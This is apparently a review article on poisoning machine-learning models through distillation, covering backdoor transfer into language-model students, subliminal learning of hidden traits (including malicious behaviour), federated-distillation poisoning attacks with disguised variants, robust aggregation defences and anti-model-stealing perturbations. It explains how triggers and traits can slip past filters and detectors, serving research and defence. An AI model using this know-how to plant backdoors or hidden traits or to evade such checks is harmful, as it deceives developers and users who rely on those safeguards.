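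De Muri and colleagues tested six existing backdoors that make a safety-trained chat model answer harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored Llama 2 teacher into a student using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Attack success ranged from 10.3% to 93.3% in the teachers and from 0.7% to 5.7% in the students. The students gave harmful answers at most three percentage points more often with the trigger than without it. The triggers used words that appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or fewer, so low coverage again explains why the backdoors failed to transfer.

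The T-MTB attack uses a trigger made of several words, three in most tests. Each word is common in the text that victims are likely to use, but the words seldom appear together. Since the full trigger is rare, the teacher's responses during distillation look normal. But each word alone still shifts the teacher's token probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, and the student learns this shift from many examples.

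They tested two planted behaviours, answering harmful requests and replying in French. The table shows how often, in percent, students did each with and without the trigger when the attacker had correctly guessed that the victim would use Alpaca.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with / without trigger | French replies, with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3 / 45.3 | 49.7 / 1.7 |
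| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3 / 5.1 | 62.8 / 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7 / 21.1 | 68.6 / 3.3 |

The backdoor clearly transferred in all three French tests. The evidence that it transferred in the harmful-answer tests is mixed. The Mistral student answered about a fifth of harmful requests with or without the trigger. The Qwen student answered 45.3% without the trigger, so distillation had removed much of its safety training, and the trigger raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

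The attack also depends on guessing the victim's data. When De Muri and colleagues chose the words for Alpaca alone, a Llama 3 student distilled on Alpaca had 23.9% attack success. Students distilled on ShareGPT, a set of real conversations, and CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks, had 7.8% and 8.9%. Students of a clean teacher give harmful answers about 10% of the time, so those two results aren't evidence of transfer. Choosing words for all three datasets raised the figures to 59.9% for ShareGPT and 36.9% for CodeAlpaca, but lowered Alpaca's to 16.9%. In their main tests, however, De Muri and colleagues report that the backdoor for harmful answers almost always transferred to students distilled on unanticipated datasets. They think this is because the same English words occur in all the datasets.

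They also ran a coverage test of the kind missing for DAR. They removed every Alpaca instruction that contained a trigger word, distilled a student on the rest, and then repeated this while putting back more and more of the removed instructions. Attack success rose with the share of instructions that contained at least one trigger word, and most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one. Since only the transfer set changed between runs, this is the most direct evidence that coverage affects whether a backdoor transfers. But single-word triggers transferred poorly, so having the trigger in the transfer set isn't always enough.

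## Can soft labels carry a trait that none of them shows?

In the backdoor attacks that survived distillation from a tampered teacher, either the clean inputs contained something like the trigger or the teacher gave slightly altered answers to them. A student can also acquire a trait when neither the inputs nor the teacher's outputs seem related to it. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

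In their best-known experiment, they prompted a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this with cats and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their student chose the cat in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no such preference.

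These students trained on hard labels, since they saw only the token the teacher wrote at each position. Cloud and colleagues also ran a soft-label experiment, using a network small enough that the mechanism is easy to see.

### Learning digits from outputs that mean nothing

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated that experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. They made two copies with identical random weights and trained one of them, the teacher, on 50,000 labelled MNIST digits. The loss used only the ten digit outputs.

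They then show both copies 60,000 images of random noise and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities over the three extra outputs, so each training target is a soft label over three meaningless classes. The student never receives a picture of a digit, a digit's label or any of the teacher's digit outputs.

The student's digit outputs classified real digits correctly 55.3% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the original result was over 50%, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in both classical and quantum networks.

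Li and colleagues ran the most informative controls, on a network with one hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16 |
| Same starting weights, no distillation | 8.37 |
| Different starting weights | 9.52 |
| Same starting weights, training only the extra outputs' weights | 8.37 |
| Same starting weights, training only the hidden layer | 73.11 |

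The last two rows show that the skill passes through the hidden layer. When the teacher learns digits, its hidden layer changes, which shifts the extra outputs because they are computed from that layer with fixed random weights. The student reproduces the shift by changing its own hidden layer in a similar way. Its digit outputs still have the random weights that the teacher's digit outputs started with, so the change helps them classify digits. In a student with different starting weights, the digit outputs are computed differently from the hidden layer, and matching the extra outputs does not improve them.

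In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose steeply as the number of extra outputs increased from one to ten, then levelled off, with a maximum of about 83%. Random noise worked better than real digit images as the transfer set. The researchers suggest that noise activates more of the network's features than digit images do.

A victim of poisoning would rarely distil like this. In ordinary distillation, the task determines both the student's inputs and the outputs it is trained to match. The student usually also has a real task to learn, which could overwhelm a weak signal.

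### Why matching moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. According to the summary in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves such a student towards the teacher in weight space, whatever the inputs are. The simplest version also assumes that the teacher is only one small gradient step away from the shared starting weights.

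The argument is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights after its step. Let J hold the derivatives of the matched outputs with respect to the weights, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step of size s to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

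u = s · JᵀJd

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · u = s · ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher unless Jd is zero, which would mean the teacher's training had no first-order effect on these outputs. Soft labels and cross-entropy put one more matrix between Jᵀ and J, but that matrix can't make the result negative either.

The same calculation explains why the student acquires the trait. The teacher's step was d = −r∇L, where L is the loss it trained on and r is its step size. To first order, the student's step changes that loss by

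∇L · u = −(s / r) · ‖Jd‖²

The student's loss on the teacher's task stays the same or falls, even though the student never sees that task. In FLIP, the attacker had to search for labels that would make a training step on clean images resemble an expert model's step. When the teacher and student share starting weights, the teacher's unedited outputs already push the student partly in that direction.

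The theorem guarantees the direction in which the student is pushed, but not how far. If the teacher's training barely changed its outputs on the transfer set, those outputs push the student only slightly, and training on true labels can outweigh them. The theorem is therefore consistent with the many ordinary backdoors that failed to reach a student.

### Does the push last?

Real training takes many steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at the shared starting point. Li and colleagues extend the calculation to many steps and find one term that always helps the student. They assume without proof that the remaining terms are noise that averages to zero.

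At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the teacher's extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two pointed in compatible directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, an angle of 89.6°. Two random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of around 0.002. The alignment was strongest early in training, when the student was also learning fastest.

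To test whether this faint alignment causes the learning, they removed the part of each update that helped the student recognize digits. Accuracy fell to 10.1%. The student still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before, and the loss curves with and without the removal looked the same, so you can't tell from the distillation loss alone whether the student is learning a trait.

The test somewhat overstates the case. Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of an update but left harmful parts in place, which also pushed the student away from the skill. The loss on digits did rise markedly. Removing both parts would have been a cleaner control.

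### What a language model's small probabilities reveal

The nearest equivalent for language models is an experiment by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. To make the teacher, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, on synthetic documents that present the bear as the animal people love most. The student, a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its own next-token probabilities at every position. They screened the passages and continuations for bears and associated words. Control students learned from a teacher fine-tuned on documents that didn't mention animals.

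They then kept only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. The preference for bears transferred at every value of K they report, from a handful of tokens to the whole vocabulary, and transfer was strongest when K was between about 5 and 30. They excluded K = 1 because it badly damaged the students' ability to predict text.

Discarding the small probabilities increased transfer. One conjecture is that this happened because Tang and colleagues didn't rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Training then inflates the probability of every token that stays in the label and suppresses the rest. The bear teacher put bear-related tokens in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the original model did, so those tokens would often have been among the inflated ones.

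In another test, they removed 43 tokens that spell animal names from the loss, with K set to 10. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control level. Most of the trait was therefore visible in the soft labels, which assigned probability to words for bears that the student never wrote. A user who filters only the text would miss this.

Only the remaining transfer could count as hidden, and Tang and colleagues caution that other tokens with related meanings may still have carried it. Someone would have to remove every such token, perhaps including words like "honey" and "den", to find out how much transfer is left.

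A teacher's measured preference only partly predicts what its students inherit. In separate hard-label experiments, Tang and colleagues found that it predicted transfer strongly when other conditions were the same. With soft labels, though, first-person documents gave the teacher a stronger preference for bears than third-person documents did, but led to less transfer.

### Teachers and students that start from different models

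Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. This fits their theorem, but the theorem shows only that a shared initialisation is enough for transfer, not that it is necessary. Tang and colleagues tested whether it is necessary, using hard labels in the form of filtered number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows how many students ended up with a higher probability for the target animal than any control student, and the median gain among them.

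| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same random weights before pretraining, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different random weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different model family | 14 | 2.5 |

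Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model and not from the random weights before pretraining. The other rows all show far weaker transfer, though chance still can't plausibly explain it. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models tended to come after long training that made the students worse at predicting text.

With soft labels, students built on the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But when Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, although some transfer had survived between copies of the same model. This result comes from only one pair, but it suggests that soft labels carry a visible trait to almost any student and a hidden trait mainly to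 students that share the teacher's weights.

Transfer also depends on the inputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the queries covered a broad range of subjects. Such queries create more opportunities for hints of the trait to appear in the teacher's text.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that, even within one model, the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differs between training and testing. The title refers to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. Tang and colleagues trained all the weights and found that traits still transferred, so LoRA isn't essential.

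The digit experiment may not be a good model of what happens in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. If the digit network worked the same way, training only its bias terms, which add constants to the activations, might transfer the skill. But accuracy stayed near 10% when only those terms were trained.

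It is also unclear how complicated a hidden trait can be. Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they studied, such as favourite animals and trees, to be simple, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests whether a student can learn something harder, the arbitrary function computed by a randomly initialised network. Results varied across three such networks. In one case, the R² of the student's predictions (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.11 higher than that of the best linear approximation, so the student had learned more than the function's linear trend. According to the paper's full title, backdoors can also transfer in this way.

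### Memorised data

Soft labels can also leak facts that a teacher has memorised. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers on random inputs with random labels, which have no pattern and can only be memorised. They then trained students on a teacher's soft labels for some of the inputs and tested them on the rest. The students did better than chance on these unseen inputs, and in some cases they got every one right. This is a stronger result than Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the digit 3, where the student could draw on real similarities between digits.

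A linear classifier shows how this is possible. Its logits are zᵢ = wᵢ · x, where wᵢ is the weight vector for class i, so two entries of a soft label satisfy

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x / T

Every soft label gives exact equations for the teacher's weights, whereas a hard label shows only which class scored highest. With 100 input features, soft labels for 100 sufficiently varied inputs determine all the differences between the classes' weight vectors, and therefore the teacher's answer to every possible input, including the ones it memorised.

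Behrens and Zdeborová similarly find that when there are enough soft labels, the student reproduces the teacher's predictions on all possible inputs. This leakage depends strongly on the temperature, but it occurs across architectures and network sizes. In the linear case, it doesn't require shared starting weights, because the labels alone determine the teacher.

For poisoning, this means that a student may learn the teacher's answer to an input even if that input is left out of the transfer set. An attacker could in principle make a teacher memorise false labels for a few chosen inputs, which the student could then learn from the teacher's soft labels for other inputs. Behrens and Zdeborová studied memorisation, not attacks, so their work does not demonstrate such an attack.

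### Accident or attack

Subliminal learning can happen without an attacker. A teacher may pick up a bias by accident, and its developers may pass it on to the next model without knowing the bias exists. The transfer counts as poisoning only if someone planted the trait so that students would inherit it.

A publisher of teacher weights could fine-tune a popular open model to have some trait and offer it as a teacher to people who distil into the same open model. Kitkana and Arora note that practitioners often start the student from weights derived from the teacher's, because this improves distillation. This also gives the teacher and student a shared start. The 9.5% accuracy in the digit experiment suggests that it would be much harder to pass a trait this way to an image classifier that starts from fresh random weights. FLIP, by contrast, works without knowledge of the student's random starting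 weights, because it relies on features of the images.

The attacker would have imprecise control over what the student learns. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teacher language models favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured the increase in the student's probability for each possible answer. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 75% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The evaluations included both students trained on sampled text and students trained to match the teacher's probabilities. A defender who tests for only one suspected trait could therefore miss what the student acquired.

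### Keeping the trait out

One family of defences limits how far the student drifts from its original behaviour. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL(original model, student)

The Kullback–Leibler term grows as the student's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. Its weight, λ, can stay constant, but in the proposed method, liminal training, it is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This schedule is meant to block the trait early, when the student seems most likely to acquire it, and leave time to learn the task afterwards.

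They tested five open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. When students trained on worked solutions to maths problems from a teacher with a favourite animal, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of that animal by 3.3 percentage points on average. Liminal training cut this increase to 0.85 points. The average gain in maths accuracy was almost the same (22.2 points instead of 23.0), although Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Rewording the prompts and freezing the network's early layers both worked less consistently.

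In a second experiment, Yanagisawa and colleagues had the teacher solve the maths problems in French and tested the student in English. The timing of the penalty made a clear difference.

| Penalty during training | Replies in French (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Liminal training | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

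Before fine-tuning, the student scored 5.5% on the French test and 29.3% in maths. The training text was visibly in French, so this experiment is about suppressing an unwanted habit, not a hidden one. It still shows that a constant penalty can have serious drawbacks.

All of these students learned from sampled text, which means hard labels. In the digit experiment, which uses soft labels, liminal training hardly worked. Kitkana and Arora measured 49.0% accuracy with it and 55.3% without. The penalty slowed the student at first, but learning sped up again as the penalty faded. This is a harsh test because the student learns only the three extra outputs, and any progress on them also transfers the hidden skill.

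A more targeted penalty acts only on the unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the direction in which a trait shifts the model's probabilities, then penalise movement along it beyond a set limit. A student trained on number sequences from a teacher instructed to behave maliciously gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. The penalty reduced this to 6.45%. Yanagisawa and colleagues had also tried to transfer misaligned behaviour but couldn't do so reliably, so it is uncertain how easily harmful traits spread.

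The targeted penalty requires the defender to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues propose a method called STIFLE for traits nobody has identified. The defender has the suspect teacher generate data for several different tasks and fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset. Each run produces an update, the difference between the new weights and the old. The method assumes that a hidden trait contributes about equally to every update, while useful skills contribute more to some than to others. It estimates the trait's direction as

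S⁻¹m

where m is the average update and S describes how the updates vary around that average.

Suppose four updates contain 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units of the trait and 1, 1, 9 and 9 units of a skill. The average update contains five times as much skill as trait. STIFLE in effect divides each average by its variance, which gives 1 / 0.01 = 100 for the trait and 5 / 16 ≈ 0.3 for the skill. The result points almost entirely in the trait's direction.

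Egan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks and a range of favourite animals. They computed the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the update for the tenth. In the examples they highlight, subtracting a suitable amount removed the preference and preserved performance on the task. Subtracting several times that amount made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which a defender could use to identify the trait.

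STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to inspect the result. The experiments cover one model, one kind of trait and sampled text, so they don't show how well the method works on soft labels. They also don't test traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, which might contribute unevenly to the updates and escape detection. Egan and colleagues regard such failures as mostly harmless, because a trait that transfers unevenly is unlikely to show up reliably in the student. That argument is weaker for a backdoor, which needs to work only when its trigger is present.

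## What happens when many participants pool their soft labels?

In most of the attacks described so far, one teacher or supplier provided all of the student's soft labels. In federated distillation, many participants each predict a soft label for the same input and a server combines the predictions, so a dishonest participant only partly determines the result. The amount of protection depends on what the participants send and how the server combines it.

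### How federated distillation works

Suppose twenty hospitals want a shared classifier but can't show each other their scans. In ordinary federated learning, they would send the server updated weights to average. In federated distillation, they send predictions instead. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, by Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, studies a simple version called FedDistill, which repeats four steps:

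1. The server sends its current model to every participant.
2. Each participant trains the model on private data.
3. Each participant runs the trained model on a public set of unlabelled inputs and sends the server a probability vector for each one.
4. The server averages the vectors for each input and trains its own model on the averages.

The public inputs are the transfer set, and the participants together act as the teacher. The server has no true labels to counteract a bad average. Some other systems send the averages back to the participants, who train their own models on them. The participants can then use different network designs, because they only need to use the same list of classes. Sending predictions also tends to take less bandwidth than sending weights and to reveal less about the private data.

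### What a few participants can do to an average

If a fraction a of the participants is malicious, the server's soft label is

average = (1 − a) · (honest average) + a · (malicious average)

Suppose two of ten participants are malicious and put all their probability on one wrong class. They can move each entry of the average by at most 0.2. If the honest average for the husky is (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) for dog, wolf and truck, two malicious labels for wolf change it to about (0.58, 0.42, 0.01), and dog remains the top class. For a less clear picture, an honest average of (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) becomes (0.44, 0.52, 0.04), making wolf the top class. In general, if a is the fraction of participants who are malicious, they can change the top class only where its honest lead is below a / (1 − a). That limit is 0.25 for two attackers in ten, 0.11 for one in ten and 0.82 for nine in twenty. If half the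 participants are malicious, they can overturn almost any answer, which is why studies usually assume a minority.

Attackers who can't change the top class can still influence training. If the honest participants are confident and correct, two attackers among ten participants can make every averaged label 0.8 of the true hard label plus 0.2 of a vector they choose. softFLIP produces labels of the same form at a true-label weight of 0.8 if it mixes probabilities, so averaging doesn't rule out a backdoor. The attacks on federated distillation described below don't test this, because they are designed only to lower accuracy.

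### Weights and logits have no upper limit

A participant who shares weights can send numbers of any size. Roux and colleagues point out that one attacker who knows the other participants' weights can set the average to any value. If the nine other participants send 1 for some weight and the attacker wants the average to be 5, the attacker sends 41.

Raw logits have the same weakness. Suppose nine honest participants send logits of (4, 3, 0) for the husky, and the attacker sends (4, 103, 0). The average is (4, 13, 0), and the softmax of that gives wolf a probability of more than 99.9%. The server can prevent this by applying the softmax to each participant's logits before averaging rather than after. The attacker's vector then becomes (0, 1, 0), and the average gives dog 0.65 and wolf 0.34.

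Roux and colleagues compared weight sharing with prediction sharing on CINIC-10. With weight sharing, accuracy collapsed when 10% of participants sent random noise instead of their weights. With prediction sharing, the server's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when 45% of participants agreed on a random class for each image and sent that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight sharing, since noise in the weights is a different kind of attack from random labels, and the server averaged the weights without checking their size.

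They also argue theoretically that the malicious vectors change the server's gradient by at most √2 · C · a, because cross-entropy gradients are linear in the label. The factor √2 is the largest possible distance between two probability vectors, and C depends on the model and the images. This bound shrinks as the attackers' share of the participants falls. However, it limits only the error in the gradient, not the loss of accuracy, and attackers who choose their vectors well can do much more damage than random labels do.

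### Choosing the most harmful class

Roux and colleagues designed two such attacks. Both assume that the attackers work together and see every honest prediction before sending their own.

In the loss maximisation attack (LMA), the attackers put all their probability on the class that the honest participants consider least likely, which for the husky is truck. Roux and colleagues prove that no other vector increases the server's loss more. In the class prior attack (CPA), the attackers instead choose the class least related to the honest participants' top class. They measure relatedness by how the classes' probabilities rise and fall together in a pretrained model's predictions. Real attackers may not have such a model, so the CPA results are closer to an upper limit.

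With nine attackers among twenty participants, LMA lowered accuracy on CINIC-10 from 80.2% to 54.6%, and CPA lowered it to 45.9%. Random labels probably do less harm because the wrong class changes from one image to the next, so the errors partly cancel out in training. LMA and CPA tend to give similar images the same wrong class, and the student can learn that pattern.

### Attacks that rearrange the outputs

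*Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) proposed FDLA, an attack that reorders the values in a participant's original prediction. The top class gets the smallest value, and every other class gets the value of the class ranked just above it. The husky's (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) becomes (0.01, 0.72, 0.27), so the most plausible wrong class now has the highest value.

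One simulation involved 50 participants with unevenly distributed data. It tested attacks on two systems, FD and FedCache, in which participants learn from the pooled outputs and from true labels for their own data. When 30% of participants were malicious and sent carefully reordered outputs, average accuracy under FD fell from 78.7% to 58.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 52.5% to 39.6% on CIFAR-10. Sending random numbers instead lowered accuracy almost as much, to 59.9% and 40.7%, and sending only zeros lowered it to 55.4% and 41.2%, so the careful reordering added little.

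These averages include the attackers' own models, which could account for nearly all of the loss. According to a follow-up paper, FDLA attackers also train on their own false answers. If the honest participants lost nothing and the attackers' models dropped to 10% accuracy, which is what random guessing would achieve, the averages would be 58.1% and 39.8%, both within 0.2 points of the measured results. The January figures are therefore weak evidence that FDLA harms the honest participants.

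The July follow-up, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reports results for honest participants separately. In its repeat of FDLA on SVHN under FD with 30% malicious participants, the honest ones reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 66.5% without an attack. The average over all participants barely fell, to 65.8%. This contradicts the 20-point loss in the January paper, and the follow-up doesn't explain why the results differ.

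Its new attack, PCFDLA, gives a chosen number S to the class ranked second and −S to every other class. The attackers change only what they upload, so their own models stay accurate enough to identify the most plausible wrong answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of honest participants under FD.

| Malicious participants | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.51 | 56.08 | 53.15 |
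| 10% | 58.75 | 53.05 | 48.28 |
| 20% | 33.90 | 45.15 | 45.48 |
| 30% | 43.78 | 41.15 | 32.07 |

PCFDLA clearly harms the honest participants. However, on SVHN they did better with 30% attackers than with 20%, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The paper's table gives no standard errors.

The attack also depends on the server accepting numbers that aren't probabilities. In a separate test, the damage grew as S increased. A server that checked for valid probability vectors would reject these uploads, and one that applied a softmax to each upload would limit each one to a single vote for the wrong class. Tang and colleagues call PCFDLA stealthy because the attackers' models resemble the honest ones. But the server in federated distillation evaluates the uploads, and a vector containing only S and −S is easy to recognise.

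Yu, Zhu and Hu developed a separate attack on raw logits, also in January 2024, in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*. The attacker prepares a fixed shuffle for each class, which mixes high, middling and low logits and moves the largest one to where the smallest was. The attacker then multiplies the whole vector by a number above 1. The shuffle is meant to give a wrong class the highest logit and also to destroy the information about which classes have similar logits. Reversing the signs would achieve only the first, because classes with similar logits would still have similar logits.

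Yu and colleagues tested the attack on three systems, using MNIST with 30% of participants malicious. It substantially reduced accuracy in FedMD and DS-FL. FedDF was the most resistant, which they attribute to its softmax and to the server doing the distillation. But in their description, FedDF applies the softmax after averaging the logits, so it doesn't limit any one participant's influence. FedDF participants also upload weights, and the server starts the student from the average of those weights. If the attackers don't alter their weights, this may protect the student more than the softmax does. The FedDF test may also be unrealistic, because a FedDF server computes the logits itself, so participants can't edit them.

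### Robust ways to combine soft labels

When many participants label the same input, the server can compare their soft labels. Anyone training a student on labels from a single supplier has to audit them another way.

The obvious choice is to take the median for each class instead of the mean, but the result may not be a valid soft label. Roux and colleagues give the example of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), whose medians are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and sum to 0.9. They rule the method out for this reason, although the server could simply divide by 0.9. They tested three other rules:

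- The **geometric median** is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the participants' vectors. An extreme vector pulls on it no harder than a moderate one.
- **Cronus**, an earlier method, finds the direction in which the answers differ most and discards the 25% that lie furthest out. It then repeats the process until only half the answers remain.
- **ExpGuard**, their own method, gives each participant an outlier score σ based on all the public inputs, and multiplies that participant's weight by exp(−σ) in every round. If an honest participant scores 0.5 and an attacker scores 2 in each of three rounds, the honest participant ends up with about 90 times as much weight.

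The table shows accuracy on CINIC-10, in percent, with nine attackers among twenty participants. The ExpGuard column is for the version that performed best.

| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| LMA | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| CPA | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

ExpGuard recovers almost all the accuracy lost to LMA and CPA. These attacks are easy to spot, however, because the attackers send extreme vectors for every image. Roux and colleagues therefore designed a way to disguise them, called HIPS. For each image, the attackers choose the honest prediction that best serves their attack and send copies of it. No check on a single image can rule out such a vector, since an honest participant sent the same one.

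Against the disguised attacks, ExpGuard's accuracy on CINIC-10 fell to about 73%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 66.8% when all participants were honest to 49.3% with disguised LMA and 46.4% with disguised CPA. Plain averaging does slightly better against disguised attacks but far worse against open ones. ExpGuard is still the better choice when the type of attack is unknown, because its worst result on CINIC-10 is 27 percentage points above that of plain averaging.

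In all of these tests, participants held random shares of the same dataset, so the honest ones mostly agreed. But an honest hospital with unusual patients might disagree with the majority, and a robust rule could discard its answers when they are most useful.

Yu and colleagues' defence groups participants by their average logits for each class and assumes that the largest group is honest. It then weights each participant by the cosine similarity between their logits and the group's average. With 30% of participants malicious, this brought accuracy close to its level without an attack. But cosine similarity ignores vector length. The logits (300, 400, 0) have a similarity of 0.96 to an honest participant's (4, 3, 0), so an attacker who sent them could keep a nearly normal weight and still dominate the average. Applying a softmax to each participant's logits first would prevent this.

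### Soft labels in a participant's own data

A malicious participant can also tamper with the labels used for private training. *Partner in Crime* does this in ordinary federated learning by putting soft labels on intermediate classes. The attacker wants the shared model to mistake one class for another, such as dogs for cats, without any trigger. Attack success here is the share of ordinary dog pictures that the model classifies as cats.

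The standard attack relabels the attacker's dog pictures as cats. To choose the intermediate classes, the attacker trains a stand-in model and looks for classes that change its weights much as dogs do. Each picture in those classes then gets a soft label with probability λ on "cat" and 1 − λ on its true class, where λ is the average similarity between that class's logits and the dog logits. If horses qualify and λ is 0.3, every horse picture is labeled 0.7 horse and 0.3 cat.

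On CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious participants, the extra soft labels raised attack success from 31.4% to 43.1% for the pair of classes with the median relative improvement. With 5% malicious participants, the median improvement was smaller, from 13.2% to 15.2%. Choosing the extra classes at random sometimes made the attack weaker than the standard one, so the selection matters. The researchers didn't try hard labels on the same classes, so it is less clear whether the labels need to be soft. The standard attack also changes fewer labels, which gives the new one an advantage.

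The researchers also tested a stronger attacker, who controls the training process as well as the labels, against four defences that inspect weight updates. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum keeps several. With the extra soft labels, attack success against these two came close to 100%. The third defence takes the median value for each weight, and the fourth, Flame, filters out unusual updates, limits the size of the rest and adds noise. The soft labels increased attack success by up to 49.2% under the median and 63.5% under Flame, compared with the same attack without them.

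*Partner in Crime* suggests countering the attack by comparing how participants' models represent the same class. In one example with two malicious and two honest models, the malicious models' representations of an edited class formed a separate, tight cluster. The researchers didn't develop this into a working defence. A federated distillation server could try something similar without access to the models, by checking whether some participants consistently give "cat" too much probability on pictures of horses.

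## Why do some model owners poison their own soft labels?

Model owners can also poison their own soft labels to protect their models from being copied. A company that sells predictions through a web service may return a full soft label for every query, and a customer can save those labels and train a copy of the model on them. This is called model stealing or model extraction, and it is distillation without the owner's permission. The owner can make the copy perform worse by altering the probabilities the service returns.

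Copying a model can be cheap and accurate. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, cite an attack that replicated commercial image services for as little as $30. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 94.0% accurate. The copy was 91.0% accurate when they sent the classifier ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object, and 89.8% accurate when they sent only CIFAR-100 pictures, which show other things.

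The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) divides protection into detecting copiers and preventing copying. Detection is hard because a copier can send the same sort of queries as any other customer. An owner who can't tell them apart has to alter everyone's answers, and so must also limit the harm to honest users. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) distinguishes methods that preserve accuracy from methods that give up some accuracy to make larger edits. Many papers also limit the distance between the original and altered vectors, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. Moving 0.1 of the probability from dog to truck gives a distance of 0.2.

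### Deceptive perturbations

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, set out to keep the top class and make the other probabilities misleading. Their method, reverse sigmoid, replaces each probability pⱼ with

pⱼ − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(pⱼ)) − ½)

and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here s is the sigmoid function, s(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)), and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The owner chooses β, which sets the strength, and γ, which sets the shape. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the husky's (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) becomes roughly (0.55, 0.26, 0.18). The photograph now looks almost as much like a truck as like a wolf.

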